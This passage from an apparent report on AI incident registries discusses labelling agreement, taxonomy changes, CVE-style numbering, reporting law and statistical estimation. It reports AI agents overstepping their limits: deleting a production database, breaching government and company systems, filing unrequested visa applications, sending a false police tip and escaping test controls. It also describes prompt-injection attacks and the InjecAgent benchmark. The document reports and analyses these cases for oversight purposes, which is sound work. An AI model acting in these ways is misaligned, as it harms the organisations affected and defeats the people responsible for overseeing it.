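They agree on 80 of the 100 reports, so *P*ₒ is 0.80. Each reader uses the label "deception" 40% of the time. If they applied it at random at that rate, both would say "deception" in 16% of cases (0.4 × 0.4) and both would say "no deception" in 36% (0.6 × 0.6), so *P*ₑ is 0.52. Kappa is therefore 0.28 / 0.48, or about 0.58.

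Correcting for chance matters more when a label is rare. If two readers of 100 reports both find deception in the same two, each finds it in four others that the other reader doesn't, and neither finds it in the remaining 90, they agree on 92% of the reports. But each applies the label to only 6% of the reports, so they would agree on about 89% by chance, and kappa is only 0.29. Serious misalignment is presumably rare among reported incidents, so even a high percentage of agreement about it could be little better than chance.

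By a common convention, a kappa from 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and above 0.80 "almost perfect".

MAST has some of the best results for agreement between annotators. Cemri and colleagues report a kappa of 0.88, but only after three rounds in which the annotators discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. When the researchers applied MAST to systems they had not used to develop it, kappa was 0.79, which is a better guide to how MAST would work elsewhere. A language model that labelled the cases automatically reached 0.77.

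MIT tested its incident tracker by having two reviewers label ten reports from the AI Incident Database. For labels that have an order, it measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which treats 2 against 3 as a less serious disagreement than 1 against 4. Agreement was 0.31 on the severity of harm and 0.56 on the level of risk under the EU's AI Act, though both figures are rough because they come from only ten incidents. Each incident had one EU risk rating and ten severity ratings, so one changed label moves the share of exact matches by ten percentage points on the EU scale and by less on the severity scale. An agreement of 0.31 between two people with the same instructions is a reason to be careful with severity charts.

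MIT also compared eight language models' labels with those the two reviewers settled on after discussion. On the EU risk levels, four models agreed with the reviewers' labels less than chance would predict. MIT then had a model suggest clearer instructions. With these, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the reviewers' labels at least as well as the reviewers agreed with each other on all five taxonomies MIT tested. But MIT developed and tested the instructions on the same ten incidents, so the model might do worse on new ones. MIT plans to hold back a separate set of incidents for later checks.

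*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* measured how well human readers agreed on a simpler task, deciding whether records in the AI Incident Database matched a precise question, such as one about chatbots and self-harm. The average kappas were 0.56 and 0.68. These figures suggest that readers can differ noticeably even on a carefully defined question, but they do not measure agreement on the database's CSET or GMF labels.

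Other studies show how much agreement depends on the task. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.76 between two people who sorted responses to AI incidents into 32 subcategories. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), annotators looked for the source of failures in teams of agents. Their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was 0.72 for which agent was responsible and 0.64 for which step was decisive. They became unanimous only after discussion. In *BenchTrace* (2026), two AI models labelled agents' failures in six kinds of task. Their kappas for the failure mode ranged from 0.23 to 0.64, after the researchers had excluded any failure that only one model considered central.

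Perfect agreement can also hide ambiguity in the categories. In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), the author and an engineer assigned the same categories to all 20 incidents in a sample, for a kappa of 1.00. Yet the engineer noted that four of the cases were ambiguous. In two of them, a model had invented legal advice or citations, and the taxonomy had one category for the mechanism, hallucination, and another for the consequence, legal liability. Two people can agree on such cases by chance, so a third might still choose differently.

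None of these studies directly tests whether people agree more about actions than about goals. A researcher could test this by having the same annotators label both in the same transcripts. Comparing kappas from different studies is a poor substitute, because kappa also depends on the number of categories, how common each one is and how much training the annotators had.

People can also agree on what the categories mean but disagree about which ones matter. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared experts' ranking of risks with a ranking based on incidents. The weighted kappa was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the agreement may be no better than chance. Experts ranked prompt injection first and misinformation thirteenth, but these came twelfth and second in the incident-based ranking. The experts could still be right,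 since they may be considering attacks that are severe, hard to detect or still to come.

### When the categories change

Any taxonomy of AI failures will need revision. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of one based on AI methods and designed before transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. It would now file most incidents under "other". Microsoft revised its taxonomy after only a year. The first version was largely a forecast based on interviews and early experience, while the second drew on a year of simulated attacks against working agents. Microsoft added seven categories:

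- compromise of the agent's supply chain
- goal hijacking
- escalation of trust between agents
- visual attacks on agents that operate a computer screen
- contamination of a session's context
- abuse of plugins and of the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to tools
- disclosure of the agent's capabilities or design

Revisions to a taxonomy can make incident counts show trends that did not happen. The first version of Microsoft's taxonomy did not clearly distinguish goal hijacking from "agent compromise". Suppose a company recorded 40 cases of agent compromise in 2025 and 40 similar cases in 2026, but filed 15 of the 2026 cases under goal hijacking. Its chart would show agent compromise falling by more than a third and goal hijacking appearing for the first time.

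A category that has been split cleanly is easy to recombine. In April 2026, version 19 of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of conventional hacking methods, split "defense evasion" into "stealth" and "defense impairment" (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). Anthropic had labelled 13,873 observed actions under version 18. Researchers can compare them with later data by adding the two new categories together, as long as MITRE did not also move techniques elsewhere. They can check this in the detailed list of changes that MITRE publishes with each version.

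Merged categories are harder to deal with. An earlier version of the MAST study, *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, had 18 failure modes in four categories, and the later version has 14 in three. If the researchers combined two old modes into one, the old counts can be added together to compare with the new one, but the new count doesn't show how many failures belonged to each old mode.

Adding categories may require someone to reread old reports. MIT's harm scale originally had ten categories and later gained psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to what people know or believe) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. An incident that caused only psychological harm might have been rated "negligible" in every original category. If MIT applied the new scale only to new incidents, harmful incidents would seem to become more common.

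Language models make it easier to reread old incident reports, and MIT plans to reclassify the whole AI Incident Database with an updated model. But changing the model can change the labels. When MIT ran each model three times on the same incidents, Claude Opus 4.6 was consistent 94% of the time on average and Haiku 4.5 69%. If an organisation changes its categories and its model together, it cannot tell which change produced a new trend unless it relabels some incidents with each combination of old and new categories and models.

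When rereading every incident is too much work, an organisation can use a sample to convert its old totals roughly. Suppose it labels 200 incidents under both versions, and 50 count as agent compromise under the old one but only 30 under the new one. It can multiply its old agent compromise totals by 0.6 to estimate what the new version would have given. The estimate holds only while the mix of incidents stays similar, which is doubtful when the technology changes this quickly.

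To do any of this, an organisation has to record which version of a taxonomy each label came from and keep the old label when it adds a new one. It also has to describe what the system did. An editor can reclassify "the agent told its user that the backup did not exist" under any future taxonomy, but has to find the original evidence if the record contains only the label "scheming".

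## Who would assign the identifiers and settle disputes

Even if everyone agreed on what counts as one event, somebody would still have to open the record, give it a number and settle any disputes. For the Replit deletion, at least three organisations could claim that job: Replit, SaaStr, which lost the data, and the company whose model Replit's agent ran on. None of them did it, and three outside databases each gave the event its own number.

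### Four arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, one organisation runs a central registry and assigns every number, as MITRE did at first for CVE. Under delegated numbering, a central body writes the rules and authorises other organisations to assign numbers within a stated scope, as CVE now does through its CNAs. Independent registries can instead number events separately and use a crosswalk to show which numbers refer to the same event. A regulator can also issue a number whenever a company files a legally required report.

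| | Central registry | Delegated numbering | Registries with a crosswalk | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who assigns | The registry's staff | Authorised organisations, often the developers | Each registry, for itself | The regulator's staff |
| Who can refuse | The registry | The organisation with the best claim, subject to appeal | Each registry, though another may accept | The regulator, if the law does not cover the event |
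| Who corrects | The registry | The assigner, or the body above it | Each registry for its records, and the crosswalk's editor for the links | The regulator, perhaps on a court's orders |
| Who pays | A government, a foundation or members | Each assigner for its own work, and a sponsor for the centre | Each registry's funders, and often nobody for the crosswalk | Taxpayers, or companies through fees |

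A central registry can apply its rules consistently, but its staff have to look at every event. That was too much work for the CARO committee. The workload might be manageable for AI incidents at present, since Allmendinger and colleagues found 9,001 of them in three public databases, less than a tenth of the number of vulnerabilities that CVE listed in 2026 alone.

Delegating assignment spreads the work and lets organisations that know the facts make the decisions. It also lets those with the most at stake decide first. The central body still has some tasks, such as dealing with assigners that drop out. When a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) loses its authority, the CVE Program takes back the CNA's unused numbers and marks them as rejected. The board agreed in August 2026 to write this practice into its policy.

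Independent registries give up the least control, but nobody can settle a disagreement between two of them. If one registry has a single record for the Hugging Face breach and another has three, the crosswalk's editor can note the mismatch but can't resolve it.

A regulator is the only one of the four that can punish a company for not reporting an incident. But its authority covers only its own jurisdiction, and usually only incidents that meet a legal threshold. According to Fischer and Presta, no case of an AI agent breaking out of a test has clearly met the definition that California, New York and Illinois now more or less share. If only those states issued identifiers, none of these breakouts would have one. An event that did meet the definition could receive three different identifiers, one from each state.

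### CVE's difficulties since 2025

CVE is the best evidence of what happens to a registry that people depend on. In April 2025 MITRE warned that the US government might not renew the contract that paid for CVE's website and about a dozen analysts. On 16 April the government extended the contract at the last minute, by 11 months.

CVE's cost is hard to establish. The Record's *Future of CVE Program in limbo* puts the contract between MITRE and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency that sponsors CVE, at $57.8 million, but that contract also covers related work such as CWE. Members of CVE's board asked to see the terms and got no answer. CyberScoop's *Behind the struggle for control of the CVE program* cites some sources who put the government's yearly spending at $60 million and others who put it closer to $25 million. Those estimates work out to roughly $500 to $1,250 for each of the 48,171 vulnerabilities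 of 2025. They leave out most of the labour, because volunteers at software companies and other organisations contribute about 90% of the material.

CISA and MITRE have since renegotiated the contract so that it is no longer close to expiring. In *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis*, Brumfield cites sources who believe that CVE has moved from a discretionary item to a protected line in CISA's budget. This makes a sudden shutdown less likely, but the centre of the system still depends on one government.

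#### Rivals and backups

The scare encouraged several alternatives. Members of the CVE board set up the CVE Foundation, a nonprofit that wants to run the programme with money from many governments and companies, none of which would have a veto. A computer incident centre in Luxembourg developed GCVE, which lets participating organisations number flaws without getting a block of numbers from a central body. Each identifier includes the number of the organisation that issued it, and zero stands for CVE, so CVE-2025-32711 becomes GCVE-0-2025-32711. The European Union's cybersecurity agency runs a database with its own numbers that also lists CVE numbers.

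CISA objected to private control of CVE, arguing that software companies have to choose between warning customers about flaws and protecting their reputations, so the programme needs a sponsor with no products to sell. Board members told The Record anonymously that the US government was only one of 470 contributors and had never set the programme's strategy. A government sponsor has no product to protect, but it can cut the programme's budget, and CISA was losing staff at the time.

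People also disagree about whether rival catalogues make the system safer. Nicholas Leiserson works at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank that has proposed a global successor to CVE. He told CyberScoop that a catalogue loses "almost all of the utility" once it fragments, and that governments are the most likely cause. However, O'Flaherty (2026) reports in *CISA's CVE program shake-up* that many experts criticised CVE as a single point of failure.

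These worries are compatible if one separates the numbers from the organisation that runs them. Pete Allor, the CVE Foundation's treasurer, called CVE "just a namespace", a set of unique identifiers that somebody else could look after. Ben Edwards of the security company Bitsight similarly said that another organisation could take over because most of CVE's software and rules are open. An AI registry could prepare for the same emergency by publishing its rules and letting anyone copy its records. A backup that reuses existing numbers, as GCVE does, causes much less confusion than one that starts again from 1.

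#### Volume and quality

Abdullahi (2026) reports in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that more than 100,000 vulnerabilities had received CVE numbers that year by mid-November. That is over twice the total for all of 2025. In September, forecasters expected 96,000 for the whole year. AI tools that find flaws account for much of the growth.

The description of flaws was the first part of the system to fail. NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database, whose staff add severity scores and lists of affected products to CVE records. In early 2024 its funding ran out and it stopped doing this for many entries, and in 2026 it stopped for most of them. In August it asked the public how to modernise the database. Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek responded in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* by proposing four structural changes to the whole CVE system. CNAs kept issuing numbers while NIST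 cut back its work on the records. An AI registry that required a severity rating and a cause before issuing each number could not do the same if that analysis stopped.

False entries are a more serious problem. The security company JFrog examined 55 CVE entries from one repository on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and found that AI had invented 54 of them. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the invented entries still reached the US government's database, and that the systems most likely to accept them as real are AI agents that repair software.

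CVE assigns numbers even to flaws whose existence is in doubt, which may help people who fabricate reports as well as those who are honestly unsure. Fabricated reports would be harder to detect in an AI registry, because anyone with the right software can test whether a claimed flaw exists, while a report of a chatbot's past behaviour may rest on a screenshot. The registry would need to state the evidence for each record and keep rejected numbers visible, with the reason for rejection.

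CISA published a plan for better CVE records on 22 September 2026. *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026) explains that the plan divides quality into governance, participation, infrastructure and the content of records. Possible measures include how fast the programme resolves conflicts of interest and how often records have to be corrected after publication. The plan sets no targets or deadlines, so it is too early to credit it with any results. The correction rate would be worth copying for AI incidents, but a low rate should not be treated as proof of accuracy, because a registry that never checks its records would also have a low rate.

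### The candidates for AI incidents

Several organisations already collect reports of AI failures, and a few could plausibly assign shared numbers.

| Organisation | What it receives | What it publishes | Public numbers today |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Submissions from anyone, mostly based on news reports | Records of incidents and the reports behind them | Yes |
| OECD | News articles, with open submissions planned | Records of incidents and hazards | Yes |
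| MITRE | Voluntary reports from companies and others | Case studies of attacks on AI | For the case studies |
| EU AI Office | Reports of serious incidents from developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | No public list of incidents | None known |
| California | Reports of critical safety incidents | Anonymised summaries, from 2027 | None known |
| New York | Nothing until its law takes effect in 2027 | Nothing yet | None known |
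| US federal government | Incident notifications, through a process still in development | No public list of incidents | None known |

The government offices may well use file numbers internally. None of them seems to have offered one that outsiders could cite.

#### Public databases

The AI Incident Database has the most experience of numbering AI incidents, but it has little access to companies' evidence and depends partly on donations. Its founder, McGregor, had hoped that companies and governments would run similar collections and exchange records. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), he concedes that after eight years this has not happened as he hoped, and that the database's editors are still refining their rules for accepting incidents.

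The OECD's advantage is that governments already work through it. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) collected 88 possible fields for an incident report from four existing systems, including the AI Incident Database. They kept 29, mainly those that at least three of the systems shared, and made seven mandatory. They urge countries to adopt the framework before building their own reporting systems, because aligning those systems afterwards would cost more.

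The 29 common fields in the OECD's framework make reports easier to compare, but regulators in Brussels and Sacramento could both fill in all of them without noticing that they were describing the same event. The OECD also cannot order companies to report, and it presents the framework as a complement to national rules. Its monitor still draws on news reports, so it can split one event into several entries or merge separate events into one.

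MITRE has run CVE since 1999, so it has experience assigning identifiers and handling disputes. In October 2024 it opened an AI incident sharing scheme, in which companies submit incidents and approved members receive anonymised data. It also numbers the public case studies in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI. Anonymity encourages companies to take part, but it prevents members from matching a report to one in a public database unless both carry the same number. ATLAS also focuses on attackers, which limits its use for failures that don't involve one.

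#### Regulators

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The office can investigate, as it is doing with OpenAI. However, GovAI notes that the rules do not require an outside investigation or oblige developers to share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Members of the public can also submit reports. SB 53 exempts the reports from the state's public records law and requires the office to publish anonymised, aggregated information every year from 2027. New York's law creates an office in the Department of Financial Services and gives developers 72 hours to report. A similar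 law in Illinois sets the same deadline.

Totals from different states will be hard to combine because the same incident may be reported in more than one state. If California counted three incidents in a year and New York counted four, the combined total could be anywhere from four to seven. A shared identifier for each incident on both states' forms would let them work out the exact total, even if the reports stayed secret. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance well beyond the state, and the design of the reporting form is one of the easier choices it could make.

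The US federal process is newer and less settled. On 9 October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force declared that AI companies must disclose incidents immediately and that this was "not optional". According to Curi and colleagues, the task force did not explain in its statement how the government would enforce the demand or what the penalties would be. It then put Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, in charge of designing a way for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents, according to Hoefer. The task force is working to a 120-day timetable (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

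A separate federal reporting channel is voluntary. In *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), NIST, NSA and CISA ask companies to notify the government when an agent escapes its controls and, as a separate step, to share information publicly. A company could therefore notify the government straight away and publish later. The agencies also advise companies to accept reports from outsiders affected by their agents, and they leave a standard severity score for future work.

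Congress could replace much of this. McGregor describes H.R. 9333, a bill from June 2026 that would define terms such as "hazard", "failure" and "safety incident" and prepare the way for federal reporting. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three more recent proposals that would each create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department. None of these bills is law. A registry that tied its numbers to one agency's definitions in 2026 might have to renumber everything within a few years.

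### When developers number their own failures

CVE lets software companies assign identifiers to flaws in their own products. The same arrangement could suit AI, because developers hold the logs and know which model was running. In July, Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent had broken into its systems, but only OpenAI could say whose agent it was.

Developers also have the most to lose from a clear record, and their conduct so far gives some grounds for concern. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached an Australian government portal for health insurance statistics, waited a month to tell the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it, and Google told the public nearly two months later, only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

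A company that reports an incident late is not always concealing it. An Anthropic model sent its false murder tip to the Philadelphia police in July, but Anthropic did not detect this until late September, and it told the police in early October. OpenAI has said that in the Australian case it was waiting to finish its own investigation and should have shared preliminary findings sooner. An early identifier would help when a company is waiting for an investigation to finish, since the company can ask for one before it knows what went wrong.

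However, developers will sometimes report against their own interest. Anthropic itself reported the visa applications to the government, and OpenAI let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face breach. These cases don't establish how often developers keep quiet, because nobody outside would know about the incidents they left unreported.

The comparison with CVE fails when nobody outside the developer knows about an incident. If a software company refuses to number a flaw, a researcher can demonstrate the flaw on another computer and appeal to a higher authority. The 72-hour deadline works because it starts when an outsider who knows about the flaw complains. When an agent misbehaves inside a developer's own test, there may be no outsider who knows about it, and then the deadline would never start.

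Developers could also shape the record without hiding anything. A developer that wanted a short list of incidents could record 20 visa applications and a false police tip as a single "testing problem". It could also say that a model misread a warning when the model had ignored it. Either choice might be defensible, which makes it hard for an outsider to object.

For some failures, no developer is in a position to assign an identifier. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, cite researchers at the University of Toronto who built a worm that runs on publicly available AI models and changes its strategy as it spreads between devices. People can download such models and run them on their own machines, where the developer cannot see how they are used. Matias and Zhang therefore call for independent incident reporting. A scheme that relied on developers would have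 the most complete records for the companies that monitor their models most closely, which would make those companies look the worst.

Outside assigners also have interests. A database with more records attracts more attention, and security companies sell protection against the incidents they publicise. Governments are not always neutral either. In the visa case, the US government was the injured party, and its task force called the applications "fraudulent" the day it heard of them.

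### Four ways to limit the conflict

#### Outside assignment

The developer could supply the facts while someone else assigns the identifier and decides whether there is one event or several. The developer would still control the evidence, though it would no longer decide how many events are counted. GovAI therefore recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.

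External auditors could compare a company's internal list of incidents with the identifiers it has requested, and so find events that no outsider knew about. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House task force has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. However, a company that hires its own auditor can choose a lenient one, which is a familiar problem in financial auditing.

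#### Appeal

Anyone with evidence should be able to appeal a developer's refusal to assign an identifier, or a decision to merge several events. This includes the organisation that an agent harmed and the developer's own employees. Someone other than the developer has to hear the appeal.

CVE's board is a useful but imperfect model. Its members include staff of Microsoft, Red Hat and Broadcom, alongside CISA, NIST and several people with no listed employer. Hundreds of organisations assign CVE identifiers, so few disputes concern a company on the board. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, so a board that included them would often hear cases about its own members. Those companies could advise on the rules but should not vote on individual incidents.

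An appeal is also useless if the logs no longer exist. GovAI recommends that lawmakers specify which data developers must preserve and require more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer. If the evidence still doesn't settle the dispute, the registry can keep the identifier, mark the record as disputed and publish both accounts.

#### Confidential reports with public numbers

A registry could handle cases where a company is willing to report an incident before it is ready to discuss it.

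1. The company sends the date, the system involved and a sentence on what happened.
2. The registry checks for an existing record. If there is none, it issues a number and publishes it with the date of issue and the words "details withheld".
3. The company quotes the number in everything it sends to regulators, insurers and the people affected.
4. The registry publishes the details when the company discloses them, or after a fixed period unless the appeal panel agrees to wait longer.

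CVE Numbering Authorities already reserve identifiers for undisclosed vulnerabilities without giving the central body the details. Doing this for AI incidents would carry a greater risk of duplicates, because the victim and the developer might each reserve an identifier without knowing the other had. Hugging Face and OpenAI could easily have done so in July. A registry that read both reports might notice that they described the same incident, but it would then hold confidential details of interest to both criminals and lawyers.

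An identifier can reveal information even if its record is empty. If each developer drew from its own block of numbers, competitors could count its incidents from the highest number in use. A registry that drew every number at random from a single pool, as CME's server did, would hide both the count and the developer's identity.

#### Legal protection

None of these arrangements deals with the main reason companies give for not reporting incidents, which is the risk of being sued. McGregor explains that anyone suing for damages has to establish a harm, and a list of AI incidents is a list of harms. Plaintiffs can often obtain a company's internal documents in a lawsuit, so a frank report may become evidence against the company that wrote it. He cites a March 2026 verdict in which a jury held Meta and Google liable in a social media addiction case, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending.

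GovAI proposes experimenting with safe harbours, rules that spare a company some penalties if it reports early and candidly. The White House seems to be moving in this direction. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* says the task force has urged federal agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents. Limits on regulatory liability would not stop private lawsuits, the danger McGregor emphasises.

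McGregor advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements in a way that does not increase liability. This could make products safer, but it produces nothing that another company could learn from or a researcher could count. He suggests that governments start with security incidents, where there is already a tradition of sharing data. That is probably the easiest place to begin politically, but it would leave out the visa applications, which involved no break-in, and many other cases in which an agent did something nobody had asked for.

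If filing a report gave a company complete immunity, a careless company could file one after every accident and carry on as before. A narrower rule would reduce penalties for the event itself or for reporting it late, and withdraw the reduction if the company had hidden evidence or failed to fix a problem it had already reported.

### Whether a number is an admission

A company's lawyers would probably ask whether requesting an identifier amounts to admitting that a reportable incident took place. It should not if the identifier is a plain number, because the number shows only that somebody described an event and the registry opened a record. The event may have been trivial or even imaginary.

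The date of the request is more awkward because it could suggest that the developer reported late. Suppose a developer requests a number on 1 March and reports the event to California on 25 March. The request would show that the developer knew of something 24 days before it reported, while the law allows 15 days, although it would not prove that the event met the state's threshold. The delay would look worse under New York's 72-hour rule.

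Descriptions carry more risk than numbers or dates, especially when they state a conclusion. "The agent submitted 20 forms to a live website" is a fact that the company might have to concede anyway. But the federal guidance's term "control incident" implies that the agent compromised its operator's controls, and a company that had chosen this label would struggle to argue later that its controls had worked. California's SB 53 goes further by requiring a report to explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident.

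Labels that describe an AI system's purpose have a less direct legal effect. Fischer and Presta explain that the main US law against hacking requires proof of intentional access without authorisation, and that no one is clearly responsible when an AI system acts by itself. An editor who files an event under "sabotage" is making a claim about the model, but a jury might take it as a claim about an employee.

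A registry can reduce these risks by routinely numbering doubtful cases, so that having a number is only a weak sign that a case is serious. Its own editors can choose the categories, which makes them harder to present as the company's words. It can also record legal status in a separate field that names whoever decided it. Refusals need similar care, because a company could cite one as proof that nothing happened when the registry only lacked evidence.

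A disclaimer on the registry's website would not bind a court, so firm protection would have to come from legislation. Lawmakers could provide that requesting a number is not an admission. They would have to limit this protection to the request, because if it also covered the facts behind the request, a company could keep its most damaging logs out of court by asking for a number first.

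## What shared and mismatched names do to research

Researchers who pool incident reports without shared identifiers will miss some matches and make others by mistake. How much these errors matter depends on their research question.

Suppose one database contains 300 AI incidents and another contains 200, and 100 incidents are in both. Together they contain 400 different incidents. A researcher who finds only half of the matches will subtract 50 instead of 100 and get 450. That is 12.5% too many, which would not invalidate most studies. But missing those matches can invalidate an estimate of the total number of incidents, including those that neither database recorded.

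### Estimating what nobody recorded

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, tagging and releasing them, and later catching a second group. If half of the second group have tags, the first group was probably about half of the population. The method also works with lists of people. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) applies a version of it to deaths in the Gaza conflict.

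In the example, half of the second database's 200 incidents are also in the first. If the second database is a fair sample of all incidents, the first must contain about half of them, so its 300 incidents imply a total of 600. For databases with *n*₁ and *n*₂ incidents and *m* matches, the estimate is

*n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

| | All 100 matches found | Half of the matches missed | 50 false matches added |
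|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Incidents in at least one database | 400 | 450 | 350 |
| Estimated incidents in neither | 200 | 750 | 50 |
| Estimated total | 600 | 1,200 | 400 |

Missing half of the matches doubles the estimate, because the formula divides by the number of matches. It also makes the databases look less complete. They seem to have missed more than 60% of all incidents, compared with a third when the matching is correct.

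The estimate depends on several assumptions even if the matching is perfect. *Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews* (2024) gives the standard ones, including that both lists cover the same fixed population, that neither contains duplicates or entries that don't belong, and that each list selects its entries independently. Independence means that being in one list doesn't change an incident's chance of being in the other.

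Databases based on news reports almost certainly break the independence assumption. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor probably draw on many of the same sources. Both are likely to include a chatbot scandal that made headlines and to miss a faulty credit-scoring system that no journalist noticed.

In a hypothetical year with 1,000 incidents, the press covers 200 of them widely and the rest hardly at all. Two databases each record 80% of the widely covered incidents and 5% of the others, and their selections are independent within each group. Each database contains 200 incidents, of which about 130 are in both. The formula gives a total of 308, less than a third of the true number, even though every match is correct. If researchers missed half of the matches, the estimate would rise to 615, which is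 closer to the true number only because the missed matches partly offset the error from uneven coverage.

This kind of overlap is common outside AI. *On the estimation of population size* (2017) notes that in studies of disease and population, people on one list are often more likely to be on the other. Sometimes they are less likely to be. *A new integrated likelihood for estimating population size in dependent dual-record system* (2019) re-examines data on injured children, very few of whom were on both lists, and finds that assuming the lists were independent seriously overestimated the total. Researchers could similarly overestimate the number of AI incidents if they assumed independence between a news-based database and a confidential register that companies used mainly for incidents the press had missed.

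One partial remedy, explained in *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022), is to draw the second list as a random sample of the population. Nobody can do this for all AI incidents, because there is no complete list to sample from, but a company could do it with the logs of its own agents. Another is to use three or more lists, which lets researchers allow for some dependence between pairs, but they still have to assume that no effect involves all the lists at once. Three databases that all rely on the same newspapers would probably break that assumption too.

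Researchers can also correct for bad matching if they know how bad it is. If a careful check of a sample shows that their software finds only half of the true matches, they can double its count. A shared identifier would remove the need for this correction, but the databases would still depend on the same news.

### Duplicates within a database

Duplicates in a single database can also create a false trend. *A pragmatic classification framework* repeated its search for cases involving chatbots and self-harm in the OECD's monitor. It found eight matching records from 2024 and 77 from 2025, nearly a tenfold rise. Many were duplicates or articles about the problem in general, and removing them left one individual case from 2024 and three from 2025.

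Even the threefold rise means little because it is based on four cases. But a researcher who relied on the original 85 records would have had enough data for a convincing chart.

### The Agent Incident Registry

The Agent Incident Registry shows how much work it takes to avoid such errors. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, academic papers, news reports and court records, and found 602 candidate records of failures or vulnerabilities involving AI agents. They looked for duplicates by comparing identifiers, sources, quotations, companies, dates and titles, and a curator reviewed every proposed match. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records, so a count of the original candidates would have been 24% too high.

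Their main merge rule combines several reports of one event into one record. A campaign also gets one record, even if the attackers used many malicious files. The later exploitation of a vulnerability gets its own record only if it has a separate source and raises a separate question about whether anyone suffered harm. Each record has a permanent number, and the researchers kept a list of which candidates went into each record, so others can check the merges or undo them.

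A record can represent anything from one deleted database to a worldwide campaign. Kumar and colleagues warn that the same number of records can involve different numbers of victims.

#### How a failure became public

The registry sorts records into four disclosure classes by how the event became public. It separately notes whether the event caused "realised harm", meaning that a real person or organisation suffered a consequence.

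| Disclosure class | Meaning | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the wild | Someone observed a real attack or attempted attack | 110 | 92 (84%) |
| Safety failure | No adversary triggered the event | 92 | 87 (95%) |
| Responsible disclosure | Someone reported a vulnerability in a product | 199 | 2 (1%) |
| Research demonstration | Researchers showed that a failure was possible | 86 | 3 (3%) |
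| All records | | 487 | 184 (38%) |

The overall figure of 38% mostly reflects the mix of classes. If security researchers reported another 200 vulnerabilities and two of those had caused harm, the figure would fall to 27% even though no agent had become safer.

Most of the analysis concerns 336 records in which a system based on generative AI took the action itself. Of these, 81 (24%) involved realised harm. The largest source, an independent security researcher's website, supplied 75 of the records, none with realised harm. Without that website the share rises to 31%, and without the ten largest sources it rises to 40%. None of these figures is the true rate at which agents cause harm, because the registry omits the many agents that worked properly or whose failures nobody published.

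The mix of sources can also create a misleading pattern, such as an exaggerated link between autonomy and harm. Among the 336 records, the share with realised harm was 8% for assistants and 54% for fully autonomous agents. But 76 of the 83 records about assistants were vulnerability reports or demonstrations, compared with 26 of the 59 about fully autonomous agents. In a separate calculation on all 487 records, Kumar and colleagues gave every level of autonomy the same mix of disclosure classes, and the shares became 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous systems. Autonomy may still be dangerous, but that can't be established from these records.

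#### Failures that a test set leaves out

Kumar and colleagues used the registry to check what InjecAgent covers. InjecAgent is a set of 1,054 tests of whether an agent will follow instructions that an attacker has planted in the data it reads. Each test pairs one of 17 tools a user might give an agent with one of 62 attacks. The tests correspond to three of the registry's 12 kinds of system: office assistants, browser agents and coding agents.

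All 1,054 InjecAgent tests involve an attacker, but the registry has 92 safety failures without one, including cases where agents ran destructive commands or published something without being asked. An agent could therefore pass every test and still delete a company's database while trying to fix a bug. InjecAgent was designed to test resistance to planted instructions, so a good score does not show that an agent is safe in general.

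The figure of 92 somewhat overstates the gap for AI agents of the kind InjecAgent tests, because 44 of those failures (by subtraction) involved autonomous machines in the physical world that did not use generative AI. Among the 336 records of generative systems that took actions themselves, there were 38 safety failures, 34 of them with realised harm.

Those 34 are 42% of the 81 harmful cases. In the collection by Wang and colleagues, the share without an attacker was 86%. The two teams may have found different incidents or classified the same ones differently. If both collections used the same identifiers, a researcher could quickly check by matching the incidents and comparing their classifications.

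#### How far to trust the labels

One curator assigned or settled the registry's original labels. A second person then checked all 487 records but could see those labels, so the check could catch mistakes without measuring whether two people would independently agree. Kumar and colleagues therefore report no agreement statistic. They marked 113 records as debatable on whether the agent itself had acted. Among records in which an agent acted, the share with realised harm ranges from 27% to 42%, depending on how one settles those cases.

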